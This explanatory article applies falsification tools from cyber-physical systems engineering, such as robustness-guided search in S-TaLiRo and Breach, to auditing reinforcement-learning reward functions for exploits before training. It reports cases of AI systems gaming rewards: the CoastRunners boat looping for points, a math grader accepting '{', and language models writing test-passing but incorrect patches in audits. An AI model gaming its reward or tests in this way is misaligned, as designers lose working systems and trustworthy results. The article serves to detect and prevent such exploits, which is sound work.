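# Searching for reward exploits before training with falsification methods from cyber-physical systems

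## Reward exploits and the idea of searching for them before training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a physics simulator or a software project, and a reward function scores its behaviour. The reward function is a program or a model. It may count points, run a test suite on code, or have a language model grade an answer. Training then makes the agent more likely to behave in ways that scored well.

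The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is one run through the environment, including every state, action and reward. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return (later rewards often count for somewhat less), and the policy's value is its average return over many trajectories. Training changes the policy to raise that average. Anything the designer wanted but didn't write into the reward function has no effect on training.

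A reward exploit is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the task the designer intended. Researchers mostly call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, describes it as "a practical daily issue".

The standard example of a reward exploit comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough for an internal benchmark. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it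 caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it has something to learn from before it can complete the task. The rewards for targets changed which behaviour was optimal. Nothing had gone wrong with the learning algorithm, and a better one would presumably have circled the lagoon more efficiently.

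### What counts as hacking a reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy used in training. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. In the boat race, changing from a policy that finishes the course to one that circles the lagoon has this effect.

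Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns one point of proxy reward and cleaning the other two rooms earns none. The owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores strictly better than another on the proxy and strictly worse for the owner. Leaving something out of a reward function is therefore sometimes harmless, but checking this requires comparing the scores under both functions.

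Skalse and colleagues' definition is strict. They prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any practical reward function therefore counts as hackable, including many that have worked well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimization breaks the correlation and leaves the agent doing worse on the true reward than the base policy did. This definition compares the agent with a policy the designer already has, whereas Skalse and colleagues compare every possible policy with every other.

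Both definitions refer to a true reward that people usually can't write down. An audit of a real reward function therefore has to replace the true reward with a correctness check that can be run, such as a comparison with a reference solution or a test of whether the boat crossed the finishing line. This check is not part of the reward function.

### Looking for the exploit first

Designers commonly discover exploits by training an agent and watching what it does. Booth, Knox and colleagues write that experts typically design reward functions by hand, through ad hoc trial and error. When each trial requires a training run, this is slow and expensive, and an exploit may not show until late. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

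The alternative is to search for exploits before training. The designer takes the reward function and the environment, adds a correctness check, and runs an optimizer that needs little compute to propose behaviours, such as sequences of steering commands for a boat, patches for a program, or strings of text for a grader. The optimizer keeps whatever raises the reward and looks for a case in which the reward is high and the correctness check fails. Such a case is a counterexample, a concrete run that the designer can replay before repairing the reward function and searching again. The search is easier than training because it needs only one trajectory that scores well, while training has to produce a policy that can cope with whatever situation comes up.

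Searching for exploits before training can cost very little. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used a language model to propose exploits for 50 software-repair tasks whose tests could serve as a reward. The model produced 127 candidate patches for $1.43. Rajan argues that people who assemble such tasks need to know, before committing computing power to training, what fraction of the tasks reward an incorrect solution.

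### Why engineers of physical systems already work this way

The method comes from the testing of cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes testing, verification and falsification. Testing determines whether a requirement holds for a finite list of inputs. Verification proves that it holds for every possible input, even if there are infinitely many. Falsification searches the whole range of inputs for one that breaks the requirement, on the assumption that a fault exists.

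Engineers turn to falsification because testing and verification each have a limit. A throttle position can take any value in a range and can change at any moment, so a finite list of tests leaves the system "almost everywhere, untested", as Kapinski and colleagues put it. Verification would cover the untested cases, but in 2016 they knew of no mature tool that could handle a detailed industrial model, such as one that includes engine dynamics. A simulator can run such a model even when nobody can prove anything about it.

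Rare faults make the problem worse. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If a car has probability R of driving one mile without a death, it has probability Rⁿ of driving n miles without one. For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough to bring Rⁿ down to 5 percent, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(R). At the human death rate, this is about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Waiting for such rare faults to turn up by chance is impractical, on the road or in a simulator, so something has to guide the search towards them.

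*Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, describes how to turn a requirement into a cost function over input signals, which makes the search for bugs an optimization problem. The function usually computes robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates its requirement. Engineers use this number to guide the search, since an input that brings the margin closer to zero is a better place to look next. Another reason to search early is that, as Kapinski and colleagues note, a design problem costs less to fix while the design is still a model than after engineers have turned it into code and hardware.

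Marzella, Bisceglia and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Simulink® Models*, searched simulations of two electric bicycle motor controllers for violations of three requirements: the motor must never turn backwards, must stay below 170 revolutions per minute (the speed at which most European countries require the assistance to cut out), and must not exceed the speed the rider asked for. They tested each controller against each requirement with six families of input, making 36 experiments. The search found a violation in 30 of them, in an average of 1 hour 17 minutes, and the engineer who had developed the models confirmed the failures. The controllers were intermediate versions that had undergone only limited testing, so the success rate would probably be lower on a finished product.

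Applying falsification to reward functions changes which component is tested. For the bicycle, engineers vary the rider's demands and check whether the controller fails. In a reward audit, the attacker varies the agent's behaviour to look for faults in the reward function. Training can also make a rare exploit common, because it reinforces any behaviour that earns high reward. A rare traffic situation, by contrast, stays rare however many cars are on the road.

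### A search that can miss things, and an analysis that cannot

In six of the bicycle experiments the search found no fault, but that alone does not establish that the controller was safe there. Falsification is an incomplete search, so it may miss a fault that exists. A sound analysis never declares a program free of a fault that the program has, but it may raise false alarms. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, illustrates the trade-off with a bank that screens card payments for fraud. Sound screening refuses every payment the bank cannot clear, so it blocks some honest customers' cards. Incomplete search is more like an investigator who goes through last month's payments and telephones the cardholders. Every theft she confirms is real, but she may miss others. The bank cannot avoid both kinds of error, at least if its problem resembles program analysis, because by Rice's theorem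 no method can catch every fault and raise no false alarms for all programs and all interesting properties. Meyer considers missed faults worse in principle, but adds from experience that engineers soon abandon a tool that floods them with false alarms.

### Does it exist, will the search find it, will the policy use it?

A report that a reward function "is hackable" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

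Whether an exploit exists depends on the reward function, the environment and the behaviours open to the agent. One confirmed counterexample shows that an exploit exists, but ruling exploits out requires a proof or a check of every possible behaviour. Since almost every reward function is hackable by the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, the practical question is whether there are exploits large enough to matter.

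Whether a search finds an exploit also depends on the searcher. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Rajan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests while behaving differently from the reference solution. It succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks. With the same instructions and tests, a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs. Taken as an estimate of the share of faulty tasks, the first figure would be too low by more than half.

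Whether the trained policy will use the exploit also depends on where the policy starts and how training proceeds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not logically determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues cite supporting experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that a language model used to grade answers to mathematics problems accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63 percent of them. A small model trained against this grader nevertheless produced only 5 degenerate answers, of any of the 14 kinds they tracked, in 76,800 attempts, and never took up an exploit. When they first taught the small model to give such answers occasionally, training on hard problems against the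 same grader led to exploitation in all three runs.

A search can therefore err in two ways. It may find an exploit that no policy would have found, so the designer repairs it unnecessarily, or it may miss one that the policy later finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers audited its environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of the faults it describes were broken tasks, not exploits.

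Some kinds of evidence are more useful than others for answering these questions. Theory can show when a reward function has no exploit of a specified kind, and how much confidence to place in a search that finds none. Tool competitions, such as the international ARCH contest for cyber-physical systems, measure how often a search finds violations, but they test requirements on machines rather than reward functions. Training an agent as an adversary can prove that an exploit exists and that a learner can reach it, but this may cost nearly as much as the main training run. Audits of real coding environments can establish that particular tasks have exploits and show how strongly finding them depends on the attacker, but without a subsequent training run they can't show whether a model would learn to use them. Controlled training experiments test this directly, but so far mostly with small models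 and often with exploits that the experimenters planted. Developers' reports cover full-scale training, where exploits matter most in practice, but they seldom include a comparison run without the audit, and developers choose which failures to publish.

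## How robustness-guided falsification works

Falsification runs as a loop. An optimizer proposes an input, such as a schedule of throttle and brake positions for a car. A simulator runs a model of the car on that input and returns an output trajectory, which records how quantities such as speed and engine revolutions changed. A monitoring program then computes the trajectory's robustness with respect to the requirement. If the robustness is negative, the run violated the requirement and the search has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the optimizer uses the robustness to choose the next input, and the loop continues until the budget of simulations runs out.

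The optimizer only has to run the model of the car, so it doesn't need the car's equations. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) assume that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always produce the same output. This lets an engineer replay a counterexample and get the same failure.

Simulations take up most of the time in falsification. Waga (2020) notes in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that a self-driving car simulator runs at roughly real-time speed, so a single run takes at least several seconds. Falsification therefore aims to find a violation in as few runs as possible.

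### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time. The smallest piece of an STL formula is an atom, a comparison at one moment, which has the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0. Here x(t) is the simulator's output at time t and h is a function that the engineer chooses. For "speed is at most 120", h is 120 minus the speed. The engineer joins atoms with logical words and attaches time windows to them. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for computing robustness, written ρ:

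| Formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| atom h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | the inequality is true at time t | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ, from a to b | φ is true at every moment of the window | the lowest value of ρ(φ) in the window |
| eventually φ, from a to b | φ is true at some moment of the window | the highest value of ρ(φ) in the window |

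The rule for "or" follows from these. "φ or ψ" means the same as "not (not φ and not ψ)", so its robustness is the larger of the robustness values of φ and ψ. STL also has an "until" operator, for requirements such as "the brake stays on until the car has stopped". Its robustness is also computed with minimums and maximums.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example. Two aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. Suppose that at one moment they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically. The horizontal distance is 50 feet below its minimum, and the vertical distance is 30 feet above its minimum. Meeting either minimum is enough, so the robustness at that moment is the larger of −50 and 30, which is 30. The robustness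 of the whole flight is the lowest value at any moment.

Time windows also make it possible to show a violation in a finite simulation. A 100-second run can refute the claim that a car will reach its destination within 100 seconds, but no finite run can refute the claim that it will eventually get there, because it might still arrive after the run ends.

Abbas and colleagues treat robustness as a distance between trajectories. If a run satisfies its requirement with robustness 5, every trajectory less than 5 away from it also satisfies the requirement. Robustness therefore measures how far a trajectory can be disturbed and still satisfy the requirement, which is useful to an engineer even when the search finds no violation.

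A monitor can sometimes determine the result before a run ends. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes how to compute an interval that contains every robustness value the run could still end with. If a car must stay below 120 and has already reached 90, the final robustness cannot exceed 30. Once the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the result is certain and the tool can stop the simulation. In most of the paper's experiments, this saved 10 to 20 percent of the simulation time, which was typically several hours, and the extra computation took less than 1 percent.

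### A worked example: the automatic transmission

Researchers often test falsification tools on a model of a car with an automatic transmission. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe, the car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The inputs are the throttle, between 0 and 100, and the brake, between 0 and 325. The outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. One requirement is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds:

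always, from 0 to 20 seconds: speed ≤ 120

By the rules above, the robustness is the lowest value of 120 − speed(t) in the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the highest speed in that window.

An optimizer cannot choose the throttle's value separately at every moment, because there are infinitely many moments. The engineer instead picks a few, called control points. The optimizer sets the value at each control point, and a formula interpolates between them. Here the throttle has seven control points and the brake has three, evenly spaced over the 50 seconds. Each input is therefore a list of ten numbers, so the search for a violation has ten dimensions.

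One such list has full throttle at the first three control points, no throttle at the other four, and no braking. The car reaches 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about +0.4. It passes 120 shortly after 20 seconds, when the requirement no longer applies. Another list, also without braking, has full throttle at all seven points. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample.

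A pass-or-fail check would give the same result for the first input as for one that leaves the car stationary. But the first input has a robustness of 0.4, compared with 120 for the stationary car, so the optimizer can use robustness to steer its search toward inputs like the first one.

### What the control points rule out

Reducing the input to ten numbers makes the search manageable, but trying every combination is still impractical. Even if each number could take only ten values, simulating all 10 billion combinations at one second each would take more than 300 years.

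The control points also limit which faults the search can find. If the three brake points lie at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, no choice of values produces two short taps on the brake within the first 20 seconds. The search therefore cannot find a fault that requires those two taps, however long it runs. Even when a search finds no faults, one could still exist among the inputs that the chosen control points cannot express.

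Adding control points widens the range of possible inputs but makes each search harder. In their work on stochastic local search, Deshmukh and colleagues point out that engineers need good insight into the system to choose the number well. Their tool, SITAR, starts from a coarse grid of times and values that the engineer supplies. If it finds no violation on that grid, it refines the grid and searches again. The algorithm in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) also lets the search move to finer divisions of time and input values, depending on how difficult the problem is. It therefore needs few simulations to find an easy violation, such as one that full throttle produces, and can still find a violation that needs precise timing.

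The choice of input format complicates comparisons between tools. The organizers of the ARCH competition offered a version of the problems with a fixed format, such as a signal that stays constant between equally spaced control points. Ernst et al. (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, report the argument that a fixed format makes results easier to compare, and the objection that it reduces the contest between optimization-based tools to a comparison of their optimizers.

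### S-TaLiRo and Breach

S-TaLiRo and Breach are two long-established falsification tools. Both are toolboxes for Matlab, the engineering software that includes the Simulink simulator.

Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented the first of them in *S-TaLiRo* (2011). The user supplies a Simulink model, the set of possible starting states, any limits on the input signals, and a requirement in metric temporal logic (MTL), a close relative of STL. The original version offered two optimizers. One was a Monte Carlo method, which takes a random walk through the inputs, biased towards low robustness. The other was ant-colony optimization, which makes choices that led to low robustness more likely in later inputs, much as ants reinforce successful trails. The design is modular, so users can add other optimizers.

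Annapureddy and colleagues demonstrated S-TaLiRo on a model of a heating system that serves ten rooms with four heaters. Each room starts between 17 and 18 degrees and must never fall below its own limit, which lies between 13 and 14.5 degrees. They described the input signal with four control points, so the optimizer had to choose fourteen numbers, including the ten starting temperatures. S-TaLiRo found a violation with a robustness of −0.429.

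If S-TaLiRo finds no violation in the time allowed, it returns the run with the lowest robustness. Abbas and colleagues argue that this run is useful even for an already proved requirement, because a proof does not show how small the safety margin can get.

Breach, released in 2010, computes robustness for STL requirements. In their 2011 paper, Annapureddy and colleagues described it as the only other publicly available toolbox that computed robustness for real-valued signals, but it could not yet search arbitrary Simulink models for violations. It has since gained that ability, and its page on the Verimag laboratory's site lists falsification with various optimizers among its functions, as well as checking recorded data against STL formulas and running large batches of simulations. Breach also works with simulators other than Simulink.

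Breach and S-TaLiRo both require the user to supply a model, a requirement and a description of the possible inputs. Breach generates an input from a set of parameters, simulates the model on it, scores the result and passes the score to an optimizer, which picks new parameters (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*). The tools differed mainly in their requirement languages and optimizers. In the local-search paper, Deshmukh and colleagues list simulated annealing, ant-colony optimization and the cross-entropy method for S-TaLiRo, and the Nelder-Mead method for Breach.

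Both tools have since used other optimizers. *ARCH-COMP 2020* (Ernst et al., 2020) reports that S-TaLiRo used a search method with adaptive restarts for nearly all the problems in that year's competition. For one version of a steam-condenser problem, it combined simulated annealing with a local search.

### How the optimizers choose the next input

Robustness depends on the simulator in ways that no simple formula captures. The robustness function may have many local minima, and the minimum and maximum operations used to compute it create sharp corners in its graph. Falsification tools therefore mostly use optimizers that need only the function's value at each input they try, not its slope.

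Simulated annealing keeps one current input and proposes a small random change. The algorithm always accepts a change that lowers the robustness, and it accepts one that raises the robustness by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For example, it accepts an increase of 0.5 about 61 percent of the time when T is 1, but less than 1 percent of the time when T is 0.1. This lets the search escape a shallow local minimum that contains no violation early on, then settle into the best minimum it has found as the temperature falls.

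The cross-entropy method works with a probability distribution over inputs instead of a single input. It draws a batch of inputs, simulates them all, and keeps the fraction with the lowest robustness. It then adjusts the distribution to make similar inputs more likely and draws another batch. For the automatic transmission, the distribution would soon favour high throttle at the early control points, since those inputs bring the speed closest to 120. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (2012) reports that, on a set of benchmark systems, this method found violations faster and more consistently than the other S-TaLiRo optimizers it was compared with.

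A related method, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the distribution's shape as well as its centre. If robustness falls when two control points rise together, the distribution stretches in that direction, and later batches vary the two points together.

The Nelder-Mead method keeps one more input than there are dimensions, so it keeps eleven for the automatic transmission. These inputs are the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. At each step, the method tries to replace the corner with the highest robustness with its reflection on the far side of the others. If the reflected point has very low robustness, the method tries going further in the same direction. If its robustness is still high, the simplex contracts. The method lowers robustness without computing a slope, but it usually ends in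 the nearest local minimum, so a tool may need to start it from several places.

Bayesian optimization uses more computation to choose each input so that it can run fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, which predicts the robustness of any untried input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It then simulates an input where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is large enough that a violation might occur. This suits slow simulators, but the model becomes harder to fit as the number of control points grows.

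Tree search builds an input piece by piece. It might start with five seconds of full throttle, half throttle or none, then repeatedly extend the most promising inputs by another five seconds. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) adapt rapidly exploring random trees, a version of tree search from robot motion planning. In its basic form, the algorithm picks a random target in the space to be explored, finds the point of the tree nearest to it, and extends the tree from there. Points at the edge of a large unexplored region are nearest to more of the possible targets, so the tree tends to grow into unexplored areas. Ernst and Fejlek apply this bias to the space of outputs. Extending a run takes the least computation when the simulator can resume from an intermediate state, which some simulators don't allow.

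A language model or a reinforcement learning agent can also propose the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model.

Most of these methods start over for each requirement. Waga's alternative learns a simplified model of the system, a finite-state machine that maps inputs to outputs, and reuses it for later requirements. It searches the model for violations and checks each one in the simulator, because the model may be wrong. If the search fails, the learned model may help the engineer understand why.

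### Flat regions

A search stalls when changes to the input leave the robustness unchanged. This happens most easily when a requirement concerns something that is either on or off. In discussing local search, Deshmukh and colleagues describe the resulting graph as having "plateaus", large areas where every input has the same robustness, and "narrow valleys", small areas between them where the robustness is much lower. Simulating an input on a plateau doesn't show where the nearest valley is.

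At each step, SITAR simulates some of the current input's neighbours, which differ from it in the value at one control point, and normally moves to the one with the lowest robustness. It keeps a list of the inputs it has tried so that it doesn't simulate them again, occasionally accepts a worse neighbour, and restarts from a random input when progress stops. These measures help the search leave a plateau, but they don't indicate which direction lowers robustness.

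Another remedy is to change the score so that the plateau has a slope. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) considers the requirement that an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Suppose the airbag signal is −1 before it operates and 1 afterwards. Under the standard rule for "eventually", the robustness is 1 whether the airbag operates after 1 millisecond or 9.99 milliseconds. The score therefore cannot guide a search towards a late airbag, because it doesn't change as the airbag gets closer to missing the deadline.

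The standard rules measure how far a quantity is from its limit, which is called space robustness. Donzé and Maler had earlier introduced time robustness, which measures a margin in time, such as how long before its deadline an event happens. Akazaki and Hasuo combine the two by averaging. For each moment in the window, their version of "eventually" takes the best value reached so far, counting negative values as zero, and then averages these values over the window. The airbag that operates after 1 millisecond now scores 0.9, because the best value so far is 1 for nine tenths of the window, and the one that operates after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. Since the score falls as the airbag operates later, an optimizer can use it to search for a missed deadline.

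Negative values are averaged separately from positive ones. In a single average, the two could cancel out, and a positive score would no longer guarantee that the run had met its requirement.

Akazaki and Hasuo implemented these scores in a prototype based on S-TaLiRo and tested it mostly on automotive models. The averaged version was several times faster than the standard one for some classes of requirement, and on some problems it found a violation where the standard version found none. Not every requirement benefited, and the engineer has to rewrite the formula to mark where timing matters.

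### Minimum and maximum hide the other terms

Even when every quantity varies smoothly, the minimum and maximum operations can hide most of the variation. The robustness of "φ and ψ" depends only on the part with the smaller margin, and the robustness of "always" depends only on the worst moment. In the automatic-transmission example, raising the speed at 10 seconds does not affect the score if the peak stays the same.

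How an engineer writes the requirement can therefore help or hinder the search. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues discuss a car that must stay below 50 km/h in low gears and below 200 km/h otherwise. They note that there are two logically equivalent ways to write such a condition:

- either the gear is below 3 and the speed is below 50, or the gear is not below 3 and the speed is below 200
- if the gear is below 3 then the speed is below 50, and if it is not then the speed is below 200

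A car in second gear has a margin of 1 on the condition "gear below 3". As its speed rises from 40 to 48 km/h, the robustness stays at 1 in the first version but falls from 10 to 2 in the second. In the first version, the gear's small margin determines the robustness until the car is within 1 km/h of the limit, so changes in speed have no effect before then. Both versions count the same runs as violations, but only the second guides the optimizer towards them.

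One remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth function to which every term contributes. A common choice for margins a and b is −ln(e^(−a) + e^(−b)). With margins of 1 and 5, it gives about 0.98. If the second margin falls to 2, the ordinary minimum stays at 1, but the smooth version falls to about 0.69, so the optimizer can detect the progress. However, this function is always lower than the true minimum. With two margins of 0.1, it gives about −0.59, even though the run satisfies both conditions. A tool that guides its search with this score still has to confirm each violation with the ordinary rules.

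Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested another alternative, which combines the terms additively, on a set of benchmark models. Whether it did better than the standard method depended on both the model and the requirement.

### Terms in different units

Masking gets worse when a requirement mixes units. Abbas and colleagues use an automatic-transmission model with the requirement that either the car always stays below 120 km/h or the engine always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), so a run must break both limits to violate it. Suppose a run peaks at 110 km/h and 3,000 rpm. The margins are 10 and 1,500, and because the requirement uses "or", the robustness is the larger of them, 1,500. Raising the peak speed to 119 km/h doesn't change the robustness. Speed affects it only when the engine is within about 10 rpm of its limit.

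If the requirement used "and" instead, the robustness would be 10, which would not reflect the engine speed. Suppose this car could never exceed 120 km/h but could overspeed its engine in a low gear. The search would then keep trying to break the speed limit, although it could break only the engine limit.

The usual remedy is to rescale the terms. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 10/120, or about 0.08, for the speed and 1,500/4,500, or about 0.33, for the engine. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the same runs count as violations. The larger term still decides the score under "or", but the speed now becomes the larger term once the engine is within 375 revolutions of its limit, instead of 10. Engineers often rescale by the range of each quantity, but they may not know these ranges before the search, as Corso and colleagues point out.

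Corso and colleagues also describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that avoids comparing quantities measured in different units. It computes a separate robustness value for each quantity and minimizes one of them at each step. A multi-armed bandit algorithm selects which one, trying every option at first and gradually favouring those that have produced the most progress.

Engineers rarely know in advance which of these difficulties a model has, so they can't rely on one optimizer and one scoring function for every problem. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) compared four optimizers and three scoring functions on a set of benchmark problems and found that the best choice varied with the model. A search that finds nothing may have failed because its optimizer or scoring function was a poor choice for the model, so it is worth repeating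 the search with others before treating the result as evidence of safety.

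## Stating a reward audit as a falsification problem

A reward audit can supply everything that S-TaLiRo and Breach require. The training environment serves as the simulator and the agent's actions as the input. The total reward R becomes one more output signal, alongside quantities such as position and speed. The requirement is:

if R is at least c, then the agent has done the task

The designer chooses the threshold c. A run that breaks the requirement earns a high reward but fails the task, so it is a reward exploit.

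The robustness follows from the STL rules. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The margin of "R is at least c" is R − c, "not" reverses its sign, and "or" takes the larger of two values. This gives the audit formula:

robustness = max(c − R, robustness of the task requirement)

The larger of two numbers is negative only if both are, so a negative result means that the reward exceeded c and the run failed the task.

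Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most industrial requirements have this form, pairing a trigger with a countermeasure that must follow it. One of their examples is that a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the robustness is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). In a reward audit, high reward replaces high engine speed as the trigger, and the finished task replaces the car's speed.

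For reward functions that only accept or reject, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines a "silent false positive" as a wrong answer that the reward program accepts. Such an answer violates the same requirement, with R equal to 0 or 1 and c set to one half. But c − R then takes only two values, so the optimizer faces a plateau. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives it some slope to follow.

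The natural choice for c is the reward of an intended run, which the designer can obtain by scripting or demonstrating the task once. If different starting situations allow different rewards, each needs its own c. With a lower threshold, the search also reports runs that earn less than an intended run. Training is unlikely to favor these runs if the policy can do the task, but if it can't yet, even a low-reward exploit may earn more than anything else it can do. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, so a second search with a lower threshold seems worthwhile for hard tasks.

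### A worked example with six cells

In a small example, an agent moves along a row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0 and has ten moves, each changing its position by −1, 0 or +1. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. Each entry to cell 2 earns 1 point, which the designer added to encourage progress. Reaching cell 5 earns 3 points and ends the run.

The intended run goes straight to cell 5 and earns 1 + 3 = 4 points, so c is 4. The task requirement is that the position exceeds 4.5 at some moment, and its robustness is the highest position minus 4.5. Some possible runs score as follows:

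| Run | R | c − R | Task robustness | Audit robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays in cell 0 | 0 | 4 | −4.5 | 4 |
| enters cell 2 three times, going no further than cell 3 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| goes straight to cell 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| enters cell 2 three times, then goes to cell 5 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| enters cell 2 four times, going no further than cell 3 | 4 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| enters cell 2 five times, going no further than cell 3 | 5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

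The last run is a counterexample. To enter cell 2 five times, the agent must arrive on its second move and return on its fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. Between entries, it can step to either cell 1 or cell 3, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such sequences. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, so random sampling finds one of the 16 about once in 3,700 tries.

Robustness helps an optimizer find these sequences because each extra entry to cell 2 lowers the score of an unfinished run by 1. But a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on runs that reach the goal. Those runs all score 0.5, which is lower than the score of an unfinished run with three entries.

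Runs that enter cell 2 four times and never finish have a robustness of exactly zero. They earn 4 points and fail the task, so they break the requirement as worded, but a tool that stops only at a negative number misses them. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, robustness shows whether a run meets the requirement only when it is nonzero. Since rewards here are whole numbers, setting c to 3.5 solves the problem. This raises the number of sequences with negative robustness from 16 to 688, so a random draw finds a counterexample about once in 86 tries.

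Finding the loop does not show that training would produce it. The agent earns the most points, 6, by entering cell 2 three times and then going to the goal, so an optimal policy wastes some moves but finishes the task. If the designer cuts the reward for the goal from 3 points to 1, the intended run earns 2 points, so c falls to 2. The best run that finishes then earns 4 points and the endless loop still earns 5, so the loop becomes optimal. The loop is a counterexample under both reward functions, but training to an optimal policy would produce it only when the goal is worth 1 point.

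Even this conclusion depends on what the policy can observe. To earn 6 points, the agent has to return to cell 2 twice and then head for the goal, so it must make different choices in the same cell at different times. An agent that sees only its current cell and always makes the same choice there can earn 5 points by looping or 4 by finishing, so looping is its best option even with the original goal reward of 3. The audit formula doesn't include the policy's observations, so it gives the same result for both kinds of agent.

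### Putting reward and task on one scale

In the six-cell example, the reward and the position both vary by a few units. Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, which does not change which behaviour is best. The unfinished run with three entries now scores 1,000 instead of 1, while a run that reaches the goal still scores 0.5. Before the multiplication, simulated annealing at a temperature of 1 would have accepted a move from the finished run to the unfinished one about 61 percent of the time. Now it would almost never accept that move, so once the search reaches runs that finish, it stays among them.

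The opposite imbalance arises if the task requirement measures position in millimetres and the reward stays small. The search then concentrates on keeping the agent away from the goal, and extra reward hardly affects the score until the task margin is close to zero or negative.

Dividing each term by a typical size removes the dependence on units. The designer can divide the reward term by the threshold c, if c is positive, and the task margin by the distance to the goal. The unfinished run then scores 1/4 and the finished one 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, whether the goal is worth 3 points or 3,000.

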